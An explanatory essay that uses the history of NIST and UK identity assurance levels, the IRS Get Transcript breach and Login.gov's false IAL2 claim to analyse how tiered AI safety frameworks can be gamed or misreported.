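# What identity assurance levels teach about tiered AI safety frameworks

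## What are identity assurance levels and AI capability tiers?

An identity assurance level rates how sure an online service can be that a user is who they claim to be. An AI capability tier rates how dangerous a model's abilities have become. The tier determines which safeguards the developer must have in place before releasing the model or, at the top of some scales, before developing it further. The US government introduced a four-level identity scale in 2003, and AI companies began to publish their own tiers twenty years later. People who work on identity have therefore had much longer to learn how a graded scheme goes wrong.

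### Checking an applicant

A government agency might run a website where people apply for a benefit and later log in to see their payments or change the bank account that receives them. When an application arrives with a real woman's name and address, the agency has to decide how thoroughly to check that she sent it. A light check lets thieves collect money in other people's names, but a heavy check drives away some of the people the benefit is meant for. *Digital Identity Risk Management*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires agencies to assess that second harm too. NIST's guidelines, numbered SP 800-63, supply most of the field's vocabulary.

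*Identity proofing* is the check made before an account is created. The applicant provides *evidence*, which NIST's *Glossary* defines as information or documents that support the real-world existence of the claimed identity, such as a driver's licence. The checker first works out which one person the applicant claims to be, then checks whether the evidence is genuine and accurate, and finally checks whether the applicant is its rightful owner. A stolen licence passes the second step because it is genuine and accurate, but it should fail the third, when the checker compares the photograph with the applicant's face.

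An applicant who passes proofing gets an account and registers one or more *authenticators*, such as a password or a security key, to log in with. A login shows that the person who set up the account has come back, but not who that person is, so a strong authenticator also protects the account of a thief who got through proofing.

The agency can leave this work to a *credential service provider*, which proofs the applicant and registers her authenticators. The agency is then the *relying party*, meaning it accepts another organisation's statement about who the user is. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, one organisation may play both roles, or several may share them. When the roles are separate, the agency learns that the applicant passed at a certain level but may never see her licence or face. The level is useful because the agency doesn't have to examine the evidence itself, which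 is also why a false level does damage.

### From four levels to three scales

The original American scheme graded the whole process with one number. *E-Authentication Guidance for Federal Agencies* (Bolten, 2003) defined four levels of confidence in a user's identity: little or none at Level 1, some at Level 2, high at Level 3 and very high at Level 4. Joshua Bolten ran the White House's Office of Management and Budget, and his memorandum is usually cited by its number, M-04-04. An agency chose a service's level by asking what would happen if the wrong person got in. It rated six kinds of harm, including financial loss, release of sensitive information and danger to personal safety, as low, moderate or high, then chose the lowest level that covered them all. If an error might cause serious injury or death, the service belonged at Level 4 even when the other consequences were minimal.

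In one of Bolten's own examples, which is much like the benefits website, a client of an agency programme updates her bank account or payment details. An error might delay her money but would not normally make her lose it permanently, and the possible cost to the agency is low for one client and moderate across all clients. Bolten put this example at Level 2. He left the choice of technology to NIST, which set technical requirements for each of the four levels in the first edition of SP 800-63.

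The single number lasted until the third revision of SP 800-63. There Grassi, Garcia and Fenton (2017) replaced it with separate scales, partly so that a service could demand a strong login from a user whose name it had no need to know. The identity assurance level (IAL) grades proofing and the authentication assurance level (AAL) grades login. The federation assurance level (FAL) grades the message that carries the result to a relying party. NIST released the current edition, the fourth revision, in July 2025, and in it the levels have these aims:

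| Scale | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL (proofing) | Limit attacks that scale easily, invented identities and the use of leaked personal data | Limit targeted attacks too, with protection against basic forgery, theft and trickery | Limit sophisticated attacks, including advanced forgery and trickery |
| AAL (login) | Minimal protection, mainly against attacks on passwords | Two different factors, with a phishing-resistant option on offer | Phishing resistance for everyone, and protection if the checking system falls to an attacker |
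| FAL (the message) | Stop forged messages | Also stop messages that an attacker injects | Also protect against a compromised identity provider |

The three numbers need not match, and one website can need several sets of them. Users who can change where their payments go fit NIST's profile for IAL2, while an administrator with direct access to many highly sensitive records fits IAL3. A federal service with a low overall impact may need only IAL1 but still need AAL2, because an executive order requires more than one login factor wherever citizens can access personal data. Older documents may use the labels differently, since IAL1 involved no link to a real person in the 2017 edition but now involves identity proofing.

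### What an AI threshold calls for

A *capability threshold* is a described level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term "if-then commitments" for developers' resulting promises to take certain precautions if a model turns out to have a certain ability. They count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks containing such commitments in 2025, with tiers that differ in their definitions and safeguards.

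OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability tiers, High and Critical. A model reaches the High tier for biology and chemistry, for example, if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat. The help has to go beyond what the same novice could manage with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, such as search engines. Once a model reaches this tier, OpenAI requires security controls that meet its "High" standard. It also requires misuse safeguards of the same standard before anyone outside the company gets access.

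Tiers of this kind now affect what companies do. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company decided on 7 August that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and then extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. By 1 September, the date of *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

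The AI question is harder to answer than the identity one. An agency can list what a logged-in user can do on its website because it built the website. A developer has to find out what its model can do by testing it, and a poor test will make the model look weaker than it is.

### Trigger, required controls and claim

Despite that difference, both kinds of scheme have the same parts. The *trigger* is the rule that determines which tier a service or model must meet. The *required controls* are the checks or safeguards that count as meeting it. The rules often accept several sets of controls, each called a *permitted combination*. The *claim* is someone's statement that the controls are in place and good enough.

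| Scheme | Trigger | Required controls | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four levels, Bolten | The worst harm a mistaken identity could do, across six categories | NIST's technical requirements for the level | The agency validates the running system and publishes its level; providers pass a formal assessment |
| Separate scales, NIST | Low, moderate or high impact, judged for each group of users | The baseline controls for the chosen IAL, AAL and FAL | A written Digital Identity Acceptance Statement |
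| High tier for biology, OpenAI | A novice gets meaningful help towards a known threat | Security controls and misuse safeguards of a High standard | An internal advisory group makes a recommendation on the safeguards, and company leaders approve or reject it |

Each piece can fail while the others are sound. Suppose a thief diverts a payment on the benefits website. The victim cannot tell which piece failed, but the repair depends on it. The agency may have rated the page for changing bank details as low impact and then carried out IAL1 faithfully, in which case the trigger is at fault and the agency needs a better impact rule. The provider may have proofed the thief at the right level, using a permitted combination that thieves find easy, in which case the list of permitted combinations should be shorter. Or the provider may have advertised IAL2 and skipped one of the checks, in which case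 an auditor is needed.

Claims differ in how well they are supported. The most demanding kind is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats safety cases as a goal and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. Most AI claims currently have much less support. Bengio and colleagues found that outsiders have done little to check whether developers follow their own frameworks, partly because public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists.

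### Compliance-floor gaming

*Compliance-floor gaming* means meeting the wording of a tier with the least effort while failing to provide the protection the tier was meant to give. It is possible because no list of controls captures everything its writers wanted. In the *Introduction* to its current guidelines, NIST calls it impractical to write levels that cover every risk an organisation will meet, and it asks organisations to work from their risks rather than aim at compliance.

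If a tier's login rule required only "two secret checks", a service could easily comply by asking for a password and then a PIN. But a fake login page can collect both in the same minute. The two checks have a *shared weakness*, a flaw that defeats two or more controls at once, so together they protect the user little more than one would. NIST's actual rule counts factors by kind. A password and a PIN are both things the user knows, so they count as one factor, and a service that presented them as two-factor login would be breaking the rule. Whether the same practice is gaming or a violation therefore depends on the wording of the rule.

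Choosing a cheap control is not gaming either, as long as it stops the attacks it is supposed to stop. Bolten told agencies to pick the lowest level that covered the harms they had found, and to weigh what each solution would cost.

People easily confuse gaming with three similar cases. In an *open breach*, a required control is missing and no fair reading of the rule excuses its absence. The evidence is the rule and a record of what the service did. The service's motive hardly matters if IAL2 proofing requires a certain check and the logs show that it never ran.

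An *honest error* is a failed attempt to give the protection, such as when staff misread a requirement or relied on photo-matching software that worked badly. Motive matters a great deal here, and the best evidence of it is what people wrote down at the time and how fast they fixed the problem once they knew. The direction of the mistakes is also evidence, because honest mistakes should sometimes be too strict. A long run of mistakes that all save money is suspicious.

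In a *documented departure*, the organisation doesn't follow the rule and discloses this. NIST permits this through *compensating controls*, substitutes that should address the same risks as the original controls, as far as practicable. The organisation must record the substitute, the reason for it, how it compares with the original and what risk remains. A provider must give this information to relying parties before they connect to its service. The evidence of a documented departure is therefore a dated record that reached the relying party in time for it to refuse. If the comparison in that record has no substance, the protection is still missing even though the organisation disclosed the departure.

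Showing gaming itself requires more evidence, because the organisation must have met the wording without providing the protection, and must have known this or had good reason to know it. Testers can show that the protection is absent by trying the attacks the level is supposed to limit. Fraud figures can also help, since NIST recommends that organisations count fraud separately for each type of proofing they offer. If most of the impostors got in through one accepted route, and managers who had seen the figures kept steering applicants towards it because it was cheap, that would be strong evidence of gaming. If there were no figures, or the managers didn't know about them, the same conduct might be an honest mistake.

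This last kind of evidence is the scarcest for AI frameworks, because what a developer's staff knew when they chose the safeguards is recorded in internal messages and unpublished test results. Outsiders can compare a framework's text with what the developer reports having done, and can sometimes attack a released model's safeguards to see whether they hold. Public evidence can therefore often show that a framework leaves room for gaming, but only rarely that a developer has gamed it.

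## How can weak controls add up to a strong level?

The 2013 edition of NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* was the last to use Bolten's four levels. Under it, an American government website could earn Level 2 by asking for either a password or a code from a printed card, and Level 3 by asking for both. The idea behind this rule is sensible, since someone who guesses the password or steals the card still needs the other. Whether the pair deserves the higher level depends on how often the same attacker gets both.

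### Two Level 2 logins make a Level 3

NIST sorted authenticators, which it then called tokens, into things the user knows and things the user has. A service could reach Level 3 with one strong authenticator, such as a cryptographic key in software that needs a password at every use. Or it could combine, in NIST's words, "two tokens rated at Level 2 that represent two different factors of authentication". Any other pair got only the level of its stronger authenticator.

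| First authenticator (Level 2) | Second authenticator (Level 2) | Level of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Security questions | 2 |
| Printed card of codes | Device that displays one-time passwords | 2 |
| Password | Printed card of codes | 3 |
| Security questions | Code sent by text message | 3 |

The last row is hard to defend. Users register the answers to these questions in advance, such as the name of a first pet, and at Level 2 the service had to check at least five. NIST's own list of attacks included looking the answers up, with the example "What high school did you attend?", whose answer people often reveal on social media. Yet five such answers and a text message ranked equal to a cryptographic key protected by a password.

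NIST knew that two checks can really be one. Some systems let a user type a password to download a cryptographic key, then log in with the key. Anyone with the password can fetch the key, so NIST rated the arrangement no higher than the password alone.

It also applied a "low watermark" to the whole system. The overall level was the lowest level among the parts, which included the proofing, the authenticators and the messages to the relying party, because an attacker will probably target the part with the lowest level. The problem is that NIST counted two Level 2 authenticators together as Level 3 before it looked for the lowest part.

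Remote proofing had a similar step. At Level 2 the provider collected a government ID number and a financial or utility account number, then confirmed one of the two in official or commercial records. At Level 3 it had to confirm both. NIST let the provider check the numbers through credit bureaus or similar databases, so a thief with a copy of the victim's file might well have both.

The provider also had to confirm an address, for instance by mailing something to it, and a stolen file doesn't help an attacker pass that check. But NIST accepted a phone account in place of the financial account if records tied the phone to the applicant's name and address and she could receive messages on it. A text message to a phone linked to her postal address could also confirm the address, and the same phone could later receive her login codes. Someone who persuaded the phone company to move her number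 to a new handset would then defeat an account check, an address check and a login factor with a single attack.

### Three ways to reach IAL2

For the 2017 edition NIST graded each piece of evidence by how carefully its issuer works and how hard it is to forge. *FAIR* evidence comes from an issuer that did some identity check of its own. *STRONG* evidence comes from an issuer whose written procedures a regulator or public body reviews, and *SUPERIOR* evidence adds both a photograph and stored biometric data. Until NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) replaced these rules, a provider could meet the evidence requirement for IAL2 in any of three ways, which the proofing volume of the 2017 edition of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* set out:

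1. "One piece of SUPERIOR or STRONG evidence", if its issuer had itself collected two or more forms of SUPERIOR or STRONG evidence from the person, and the provider validated it directly with that issuer.
2. "Two pieces of STRONG evidence".
3. "One piece of STRONG evidence plus two pieces of FAIR evidence".

The second and third options imply that two FAIR documents are worth one STRONG one, but NIST did not show how it derived this equivalence. NIST built the evidence list for IAL3 the same way, with two STRONG pieces plus one FAIR piece as one of the options. The difference in required documents between IAL2 and IAL3 could therefore be a single FAIR item.

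Both IAL2 and IAL3 also required a minimum check on the applicant that no number of documents could replace. At IAL2, the provider had to link the applicant to the evidence by a STRONG method, which meant comparing her with the photograph or biometric data on her strongest document. IAL3 required a biometric comparison, with the applicant present in person or under live remote supervision.

The extra documents also added less assurance than it seems. NIST's *IAL2 Remote Identity Proofing* (2020) explained that a provider generally verified the set as a whole. If three pieces of evidence all referred to the same person, it needed to compare the applicant only with the strongest. Suppose a thief has a woman's real driving licence and two weaker documents in her name. He has to obtain more documents, but the weaker ones only add evidence that she exists, which was not in question. To establish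 whether he is that woman, the provider relies on the face comparison and on a code that it had to send to a confirmed address.

### Questions about the applicant's past

*Knowledge-based verification* uses a quiz instead of a face comparison. The provider asks the applicant about facts from a credit file or public records, such as which of several streets they have lived on or how much their monthly car payment is. This is cheap and quick, and the applicant doesn't need a document or a camera.

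NIST's 2017 rules for these quizzes required applicants to answer at least four questions correctly. The rules also required at least four options for each multiple-choice question, limited applicants to three attempts, and prohibited questions with unchanging answers, such as "What was your first car?" A stranger who guesses blindly at four questions with four options each has a 1 in 256 chance of passing on each attempt, or a little over 1% across all three.

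But a thief with a stolen copy of the credit file can answer all four questions, because the answers all come from that file. A fifth question would cut the blind guesser's chance to 1 in 1,024 without lowering the thief's. The theft also does lasting harm, because the victim can't change where she lived in 2015 the way she could change a leaked password.

NIST responded by forbidding questions whose answers people could find in public, buy, or get on the black market. A provider can hardly know what criminals hold on each applicant, so taking the ban seriously would have meant dropping most questions drawn from credit files. The method NIST recommended holds up best. In it, the provider asks about a recent transaction it took part in. It might send small deposits to the applicant's bank account and ask for the exact amounts. This tests whether she controls the account, which is a much better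 test than asking about her biography.

NIST also limited quizzes to tying the applicant to one piece of evidence, at FAIR strength, and banned them from in-person proofing. IAL2 required a STRONG method, so a provider that relied on questions alone did not meet it, however many it asked. NIST concluded in 2020 that a quiz could never be the only verification at that level, and wrote that it "presents very limited strength to the verification process".

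### What a second check is worth

The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from any real service. Suppose an impostor passes each of two checks with probability *p* = 0.2. If the checks are independent, he passes both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If they tend to fail together, the formula needs another term:

P(passes both) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two results, which is 0 when passing one check doesn't change the chance of passing the other and 1 when the same impostors always pass both. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), so the second half of the formula is the covariance of the two checks. At p = 0.2 the variance is 0.16, and a correlation of 0.5 adds 0.08 to the original 0.04.

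| Correlation between the checks | Probability of passing both | Of 20 impostors who pass the first check, the second stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.20 | None |

All three rows count as "two checks", so an auditor working from a list of required controls will tick the same boxes for each, even though five times as many impostors get through in the last row as in the first.

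Negative correlation is better still. With *p* = 0.2, the correlation can fall as low as −0.25, where nobody who passes one check passes the other. Designers should prefer negatively correlated pairs, in which whatever beats one check is useless against the other. For example, a gang abroad that can buy a million credit files would have difficulty picking up a million letters.

NIST's rule about different factors is best read as a rough proxy for low correlation. It works against guessing and ordinary theft. But a fake login page can collect a texted code as easily as a password or PIN, and pass it to the real site immediately. In 2013 NIST required strong resistance to this kind of interception only at Level 4, so a Level 3 pair could meet all the token rules and still be defeated by it. NIST still allows two single-factor authenticators to combine for AAL2, but one must now be physical.

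The correlation between two checks depends on the attack, so no single figure can be measured and published next to their level. The password and the text message are close to independent against someone guessing, but their correlation is close to 1 against a live phishing page. If criminals change their methods, a combination can lose most of its value even if the service and the rule stay the same.

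### The attacker picks the route

Testing can also overstate the strength of a tier that accepts several combinations of controls. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a provider offers three routes to the same level, and an impostor has a 2% chance of getting through the first, 4% the second and 20% the third. Among honest applicants, 90% take the first route, 8% take the second, and 2% take the third, which exists for people who can't use the others. If testers spread their fake applications in those proportions, only about 2.5% will succeed and the provider will look good, even though an impostor who chooses the third route has a 20% chance.

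Real impostors won't spread themselves across the routes like that. Those who know about the third route will use it and succeed 20% of the time. If a failure on one route doesn't count against them on the next, they can try all three and succeed about 25% of the time, assuming the results are independent. So an extra route can never make a tier safer against someone who is free to choose.

The relying party can't correct for this if it receives only the level. An agency that is told only that a user meets IAL2 doesn't know whether the user took the 2% route or the 20% route, so it has to plan for the 20%.

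Providers can limit the choice, for example by opening the third route only to applicants who have failed the first and examining those cases more closely. NIST did a little of this in 2017, when it required providers to prefer the normal evidence rules and allowed a *trusted referee*, a person who helps with the proofing, for applicants who couldn't meet them. But a thief can just as easily claim to have no passport.

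### Adding, taking the lowest, or listing

The British government's guide, *How to prove and verify someone's identity*, is more explicit than the American rules about how checks combine. It has five scored checks:

- *Strength* is how hard the evidence is to forge and how well its issuer checked the person.
- *Validity* is whether this particular piece of evidence is genuine.
- *Activity history* is whether the identity has left a trail over time.
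- *Identity fraud* is whether counter-fraud databases have any warning about it.
- *Verification* is whether the applicant is the person the identity belongs to.

The identity fraud check has a top score of 3 and each of the others has a top score of 4. A companion page, *Identity profiles*, lists every accepted set of scores. There are 32, of which six give low confidence, eight medium, nine high and nine very high. A service has to match or beat every number in one profile, and the instruction is blunt: "Do not add your scores up." (The government has since reissued the guide as *How to check someone's identity* (2026) and treats the text described here as version 0.4.)

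If the scores were added together, an impostor could reach the top level. Suppose a man borrows his cousin's biometric passport, and the cousin has a long, clean financial record. The passport scores 4 for strength and, after a thorough examination, 4 for validity. The cousin's history scores 4, and the fraud database checks score the maximum of 3. That makes 15 points before anyone has looked at the man's face, and the profiles that give very high confidence from one piece of evidence add up to only 12 or 13. Under the real rules he doesn't reach even low confidence, because every profile requires at least 1 for verification.

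The profiles do permit trades, as these four show. Each of them uses one piece of evidence.

| Profile | Strength | Validity | Activity history | Identity fraud | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, M1B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium, M1C | 3 | 3 | Not needed | Not needed | 3 |
| Medium, M1D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| High, H1B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A service that moves from M1B to M1C can drop the history and fraud checks, but it has to examine the document more closely and match the person to it more reliably. Across all 32 profiles, the verification score is at least 1 for low confidence, 2 for medium, and 3 for high and very high. A score of 3 requires matching the person to a photograph or biometric data, so a service that needs high or very high confidence can't replace that match with stronger checks elsewhere.

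The British rules also address one kind of shared weakness, where several documents all rest on the same check. If a service collects several documents, *Identity profiles* requires them to come from different organisations, or from one organisation that checked the person in a different way for each.

Weak controls can still add up within an individual score. Under *How to prove and verify someone's identity*, a service can earn a verification score of 1 by asking one high-quality multiple-choice question, two of medium quality or four of low quality. For a score of 2, it can ask one medium-quality multiple-choice question and five low-quality ones. The ban on information known to be on the dark web applies only to high-quality questions, so the weakest questions are also the most likely to have leaked answers.

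As safeguards, the answers for a score of 2 have to change over time, which makes old stolen data less useful, and the questions should draw on at least two sources. But medium confidence is supposed to stop impostors who have private information. The guide's example is someone in the HR department of the victim's employer, who can read this month's payslip. Several medium profiles need only a 2 for verification, so a service can reach medium confidence with questions that are weak against this kind of impostor.

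Setting the overall level by the lowest component, as NIST did with its low watermark, prevents this sort of stacking, because five poor questions still rate as poor. But the rule is crude, since an applicant with three decent documents gets no more credit than an applicant with one. It also doesn't account for shared weaknesses, so two Level 3 controls that the same attack defeats still rate Level 3 together.

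Listing the accepted sets of controls seems the best of these rules, mostly because a reviewer has to examine each set before it is listed. Reviewers can still make mistakes, especially with 32 profiles, but they can then delete the named profile that was wrong. A points scheme allows many bad combinations that nobody has written down.

### Why offer several routes at all

Allowing only the strongest combination would shut out a lot of honest people. NIST said that accepting a wide range of techniques at IAL2 would help catch fraud, lead more people to use the services, and cause fewer legitimate applicants to fail. In 2020 it added that remote proofing reaches more of the population and costs less for both sides. It said its remote rules attempted a "pragmatic balance" between access and security, and admitted that inspecting a document is much harder through a camera.

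Britain extended this approach. Government Digital Service's *Improving the government's identity standards* (2019) announced many new profiles, giving services more ways to reach the confidence they needed. A pensioner with no passport or driving licence might have a bus pass with her photograph, a birth certificate and a rental agreement, each of which scores 2 for strength. Together, the three can support medium confidence, and even high confidence if the service confirms that they are genuine, finds enough history, runs the fraud checks and matches her face to the photograph at a score of 3. People who know her can also vouch for her, which the service can score as evidence.

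Even under a strict rule, this woman would still be owed her pension, and somebody at a counter or on a phone line would have to improvise a way to pay her. That exception, which nobody would have scored, might well be weaker than any profile on the list.

The case for flexibility weakens as the choice of controls passes from the people who write the standard to the people who must meet it. In its guidance on assessing conformance, NIST (2020) stated the criteria as outcomes so that organisations would be free to tailor controls to their risks and users. This is reasonable if someone measures the outcomes, but otherwise a provider can call its cheapest route equivalent with little evidence to contradict it.

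A substitute control is justified when it stops the same impostor the missing control would have stopped. The pensioner's route meets this standard fairly well. A weaker document is easier to forge, but the history and fraud checks make it harder to pass off an invented person, and the face match guards against a thief who has taken her papers. Two extra FAIR documents would do much less to show that the applicant is the person they claim to be, and four more questions from the same credit file would do almost nothing.

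## What went wrong when services claimed a level?

In May 2015 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, discovered that thieves had been getting past its identity questions, which were based on credit files, and reading other people's tax records. The failure began when the IRS rated the service that gave access to those records as low risk. In the best-known failure of the following years, Login.gov, a government login service, sold its product as meeting an identity assurance level that it had never met.

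### The IRS rates its tax records as low risk

The breached service, Get Transcript, opened in January 2014 and let taxpayers see their past tax information, including their returns line by line. A thief who can read someone's last return can write a convincing new one in that person's name and claim the refund. The IRS gave out 23 million transcripts between October 2014 and mid-April 2015, according to *Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen Electronic Authentication Process Controls* (2016), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS.

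TIGTA's *Improved Tax Return Filing and Tax Account Access Authentication Processes and Procedures* (2015) lists the steps a new user took to create an account. She confirmed an email address with a code, then entered her taxpayer number, date of birth, filing status and the address from her latest return. She then answered questions drawn from her credit report and other data, and chose a username and password.

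Nearly all of this tests what the applicant knows. Nextgov's *After Transcript Hack, IRS Still Evaluates Stronger Sign-On Measures* (2015) reported that the email address given for the code didn't have to match the one on the taxpayer's record. A thief could give his own address, so the auditors counted the whole sequence as a single factor and didn't treat the code as a second one.

The IRS did carry out the risk assessment that Bolten's memorandum required. J. Russell George, who headed TIGTA, told the Senate in *Cybersecurity and Protecting Taxpayer Information* (2016) that the IRS had rated the risk as low for both taxpayers and itself. The IRS defined a low rating to mean that an impostor was unlikely to obtain and use the information, and that controls were in place to stop or at least hinder him.

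The reasoning was circular because the rating should have determined which controls the service needed, but it was based on the assumption that the existing ones worked. Bolten wanted agencies to consider what would happen if those controls failed. On a site that held tax returns, an impostor could learn somebody's income and steal their refund. TIGTA treated Get Transcript as a high-risk service that needed more than one authentication factor.

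The IRS estimated that thieves might have got into 724,000 accounts. It linked about 252,400 potentially fraudulent returns to the incident and stopped most of the refunds, but it had already paid out $490 million on 63,000 of them. TIGTA reported the IRS's warning that some of the suspicious visits might prove legitimate, since a family or a tax preparer could have used one email address for several accounts. About 22% of honest taxpayers couldn't get through the checks, which were easy for thieves with the right stolen data.

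The process had faults besides the low rating. TIGTA found that it did not meet NIST's standard even for single-factor authentication. No one was monitoring the logs properly either. In July 2014, ten months before the IRS discovered the attack, one user tried to authenticate 902 times within 24 hours.

At Level 3, the IRS would have had to send a code to a phone or email address already associated with the taxpayer. Thieves working from stolen files would often have failed that check. But a better rating helps only if the agency acts on it. In assessments in 2011 and 2015, the IRS concluded that another group of online tools, e-Services, needed multifactor login. TIGTA found in a 2018 audit that the IRS had kept single-factor login there.

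However, a service that falls short of its assessed level may still have adequate protection. In 2019 TIGTA reported that 26 of the IRS's public-facing applications, half of the total, were below the level their assessments called for. The auditors still thought the IRS's reasons were reasonable, given its analysis of the transactions and its compensating controls. These cases resemble the documented departures that NIST permits. The IRS had admitted the shortfall and explained it, so the auditors could examine both the shortfall and the explanation. Get Transcript's low rating hid its shortfall by indicating that the service needed little protection.

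### Four agencies keep the credit-file questions

The 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit bureau, exposed the kind of data that supplies the answers to such questions. Two years later, four federal bodies were still asking them: the Social Security Administration, the Postal Service, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services. ThinkAdvisor's *Social Security, Postal Service Using Outdated ID Verification Methods* (2019) named the four, based on a finding in *Data Protection* (2019) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

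Whether any of the four was breaking a rule depended on the level its service needed. NIST's 2017 edition ruled out a quiz as the only verification at IAL2, and agencies had a year to comply. But a service that needed only IAL1 could keep its quiz, because IAL1 required no checks at the time.

GAO was more worried about security than about labels. Elizabeth Warren's Senate office (2019) quoted its warning that data from breaches like Equifax's "could be used fraudulently". GAO was describing a risk, not counting thefts, so the warning is weaker evidence of harm than the refunds the IRS paid out.

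The agencies had some excuse. GAO acknowledged that agencies had struggled with alternatives such as having applicants photograph an ID card with a phone, partly because not every applicant has a mobile phone. GAO's recommendations, reprinted in GovForum (2019), went beyond telling the four agencies to stop. GAO also asked NIST for guidance on how to adopt safer methods, and asked the Office of Management and Budget to make agencies report their progress. These requests show that NIST had been clearer about which check to abandon than about how to replace it, and that an agency could keep the old check without having to explain why.

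Packet Storm's *4 US Agencies Dont Properly Verify Your Data* noted that the IRS and the General Services Administration (GSA) had dropped the questions. But dropping this weak check did not bring Login.gov, which GSA runs, up to IAL2.

### Login.gov sells a level it has not reached

GSA, which provides shared services to the rest of the American government, launched Login.gov in April 2017 so that people could use one account across many agencies. NIST published its three separate scales two months later. IAL2 required the provider to have a trained person compare the applicant with her strongest document, or to have software match a selfie to it. In *The Technical and Operational Capabilities of Login.gov* (2023), GSA's inspector general, Carol Fortine Ochoa, told Congress that the service had done neither and had "never met the technical requirements" for IAL2.

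It did perform other checks. *Identity Verification* (Cruz Cain, 2026), a GAO official's testimony to Congress, describes the online process without face matching. The applicant uploads pictures of both sides of a state ID card. Contractors look for signs of tampering and check that the data belong to a single person, and another service checks the licence details. The process also checks whether the phone number belongs to the applicant.

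These steps help detect forged cards and invented people, but none of them confirms that the applicant is the person on the card. A son who has his mother's licence, knows her Social Security number and can pick up her phone would probably pass them all.

Between September 2018 and January 2022, GSA claimed in 18 agreements with other agencies that Login.gov met IAL2 or was consistent with it. Nextgov's *GSA officials misled agencies about Login-dot-gov* reported this in March 2023, when Inspector General Ochoa published her findings. According to Ochoa, GSA knowingly billed 22 agencies more than $10 million for services that included the supposed IAL2 proofing. That total therefore covers more than the missing comparison.

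The following dates come from Ochoa, GAO's *Identity Verification* (2024) and Nextgov.

| Date | Inside GSA | What GSA claimed or disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | By some accounts, the Login.gov team already knew of the gap | The first agreements claimed IAL2 |
| 2019 | Login.gov's leaders and staff discussed the gap | The chief information officer recorded that the system could support IAL2, and GSA began charging for it |
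| 2020 | Officials learned that IAL2 services were not available | GSA continued to charge |
| 24 June 2021 | The director of Login.gov's parent division suspended work on biometric comparison | Customers heard nothing |
| September 2021 | The work remained suspended | GSA told a government technology fund that Login.gov complied with IAL2 |
| 3 February 2022 | Senior officials had learned of the gap in January, by GSA's account | GSA told customers that the service did not comply |

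The fund's board awarded Login.gov just over $187 million. Four days after the notice to customers, GSA's deputy administrator told the board that the application contained statements "that could be interpreted to say" the service met NIST's guidelines. Ochoa pointed out that the application had said so unequivocally. GSA also kept billing agencies for IAL2 after telling them they weren't getting it.

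Ochoa found that senior leaders at Login.gov and its parent division had learned of the gap at several points in the three years before January 2022. One person who worked there told her investigators that "no one was at the wheel" on IAL2 decisions. Sonny Hashmi, who ran the part of GSA responsible for Login.gov, said that GSA officials discovered the problem in January 2022, opened a review and then referred the matter to the inspector general. His account may well be true of the people above the programme.

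### The defence of the missing check

Login.gov lacked the control that links an applicant to the evidence, and nothing else in its process made that link. Some staff said that the service still met the "spirit" of IAL2, but this kind of defence can be reasonable only if other checks protect people just as well.

The stronger defence was about equity. The division's director cited the discriminatory impact of facial recognition when he suspended work on biometric comparison in June 2021. If matching software rejects honest applicants of one race more often than others, those applicants have more trouble getting benefits they are owed, so a public agency has good reason to hesitate before requiring the software. NIST took the concern seriously enough to include testing requirements and performance thresholds for biometrics in its December 2022 draft.

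*Login.gov Debuts In-Person Identity Verification at Post Offices*, from the privacy organisation EPIC, reported that EPIC and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged NIST to change IAL2 so that it wouldn't force agencies into large-scale biometric monitoring. They were especially concerned because deepfakes and data breaches were making biometrics less secure. EPIC did accept that comparing one face with one verified document is more reliable than other uses of the technology.

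These equity concerns are a decent argument for a different standard, or for a different way of meeting the existing one. NIST allowed a person to make the comparison instead of software, and GSA later piloted proofing at post offices, finishing in March 2024. NIST's rules also allowed a comparable control if the organisation documented it. In response to the equity defence, the inspector general said that GSA had documented no such control.

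The dates also weaken this defence. GSA had been claiming IAL2 since September 2018, so a decision in June 2021 can't explain the first two and a half years. Yet in its February 2022 notice, GSA gave the decision on facial recognition as the reason Login.gov didn't comply. As Ochoa observed, this led customers to believe that the service had complied before the decision. Even a sincere concern about fairness was no reason to wait seven months to tell customers. If told, an agency that shared the concern could have knowingly accepted the weaker check and added its own protections.

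Login.gov's IAL2 claim was therefore an open breach. It wasn't compliance-floor gaming, because the service never met IAL2's written requirements. Honest error can't explain the whole period either, because leaders who knew about the gap let the claim stand.

### Where Login.gov stands now

After the inspector general's report, GSA changed its documents to say that Login.gov offered only IAL1. This was accurate but uninformative, because a service that checked nothing would have had the same label as one that examined ID cards and licence records. The lack of a level between IAL1 and the one GSA had falsely claimed doesn't excuse the false label, but such a wide gap does make it tempting to claim the higher level.

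An independent assessor certified a new version of the service at IAL2 in October 2024, and GSA (2024) said the certificate covered both online and in-person proofing. The online proofing matches a selfie to the photograph on the applicant's ID. GSA still sells the older service, which Login.gov's help page *What Is IAL2?* now labels non-IAL2.

An agency that wants the new service can choose between two settings. One requires a face match from every user, including those who have already passed the older checks. The other requires it only from users Login.gov hasn't yet verified. On its page, Login.gov claims to meet IAL2 only for the first setting, so an agency that picks the second can at least see that it is choosing the weaker option.

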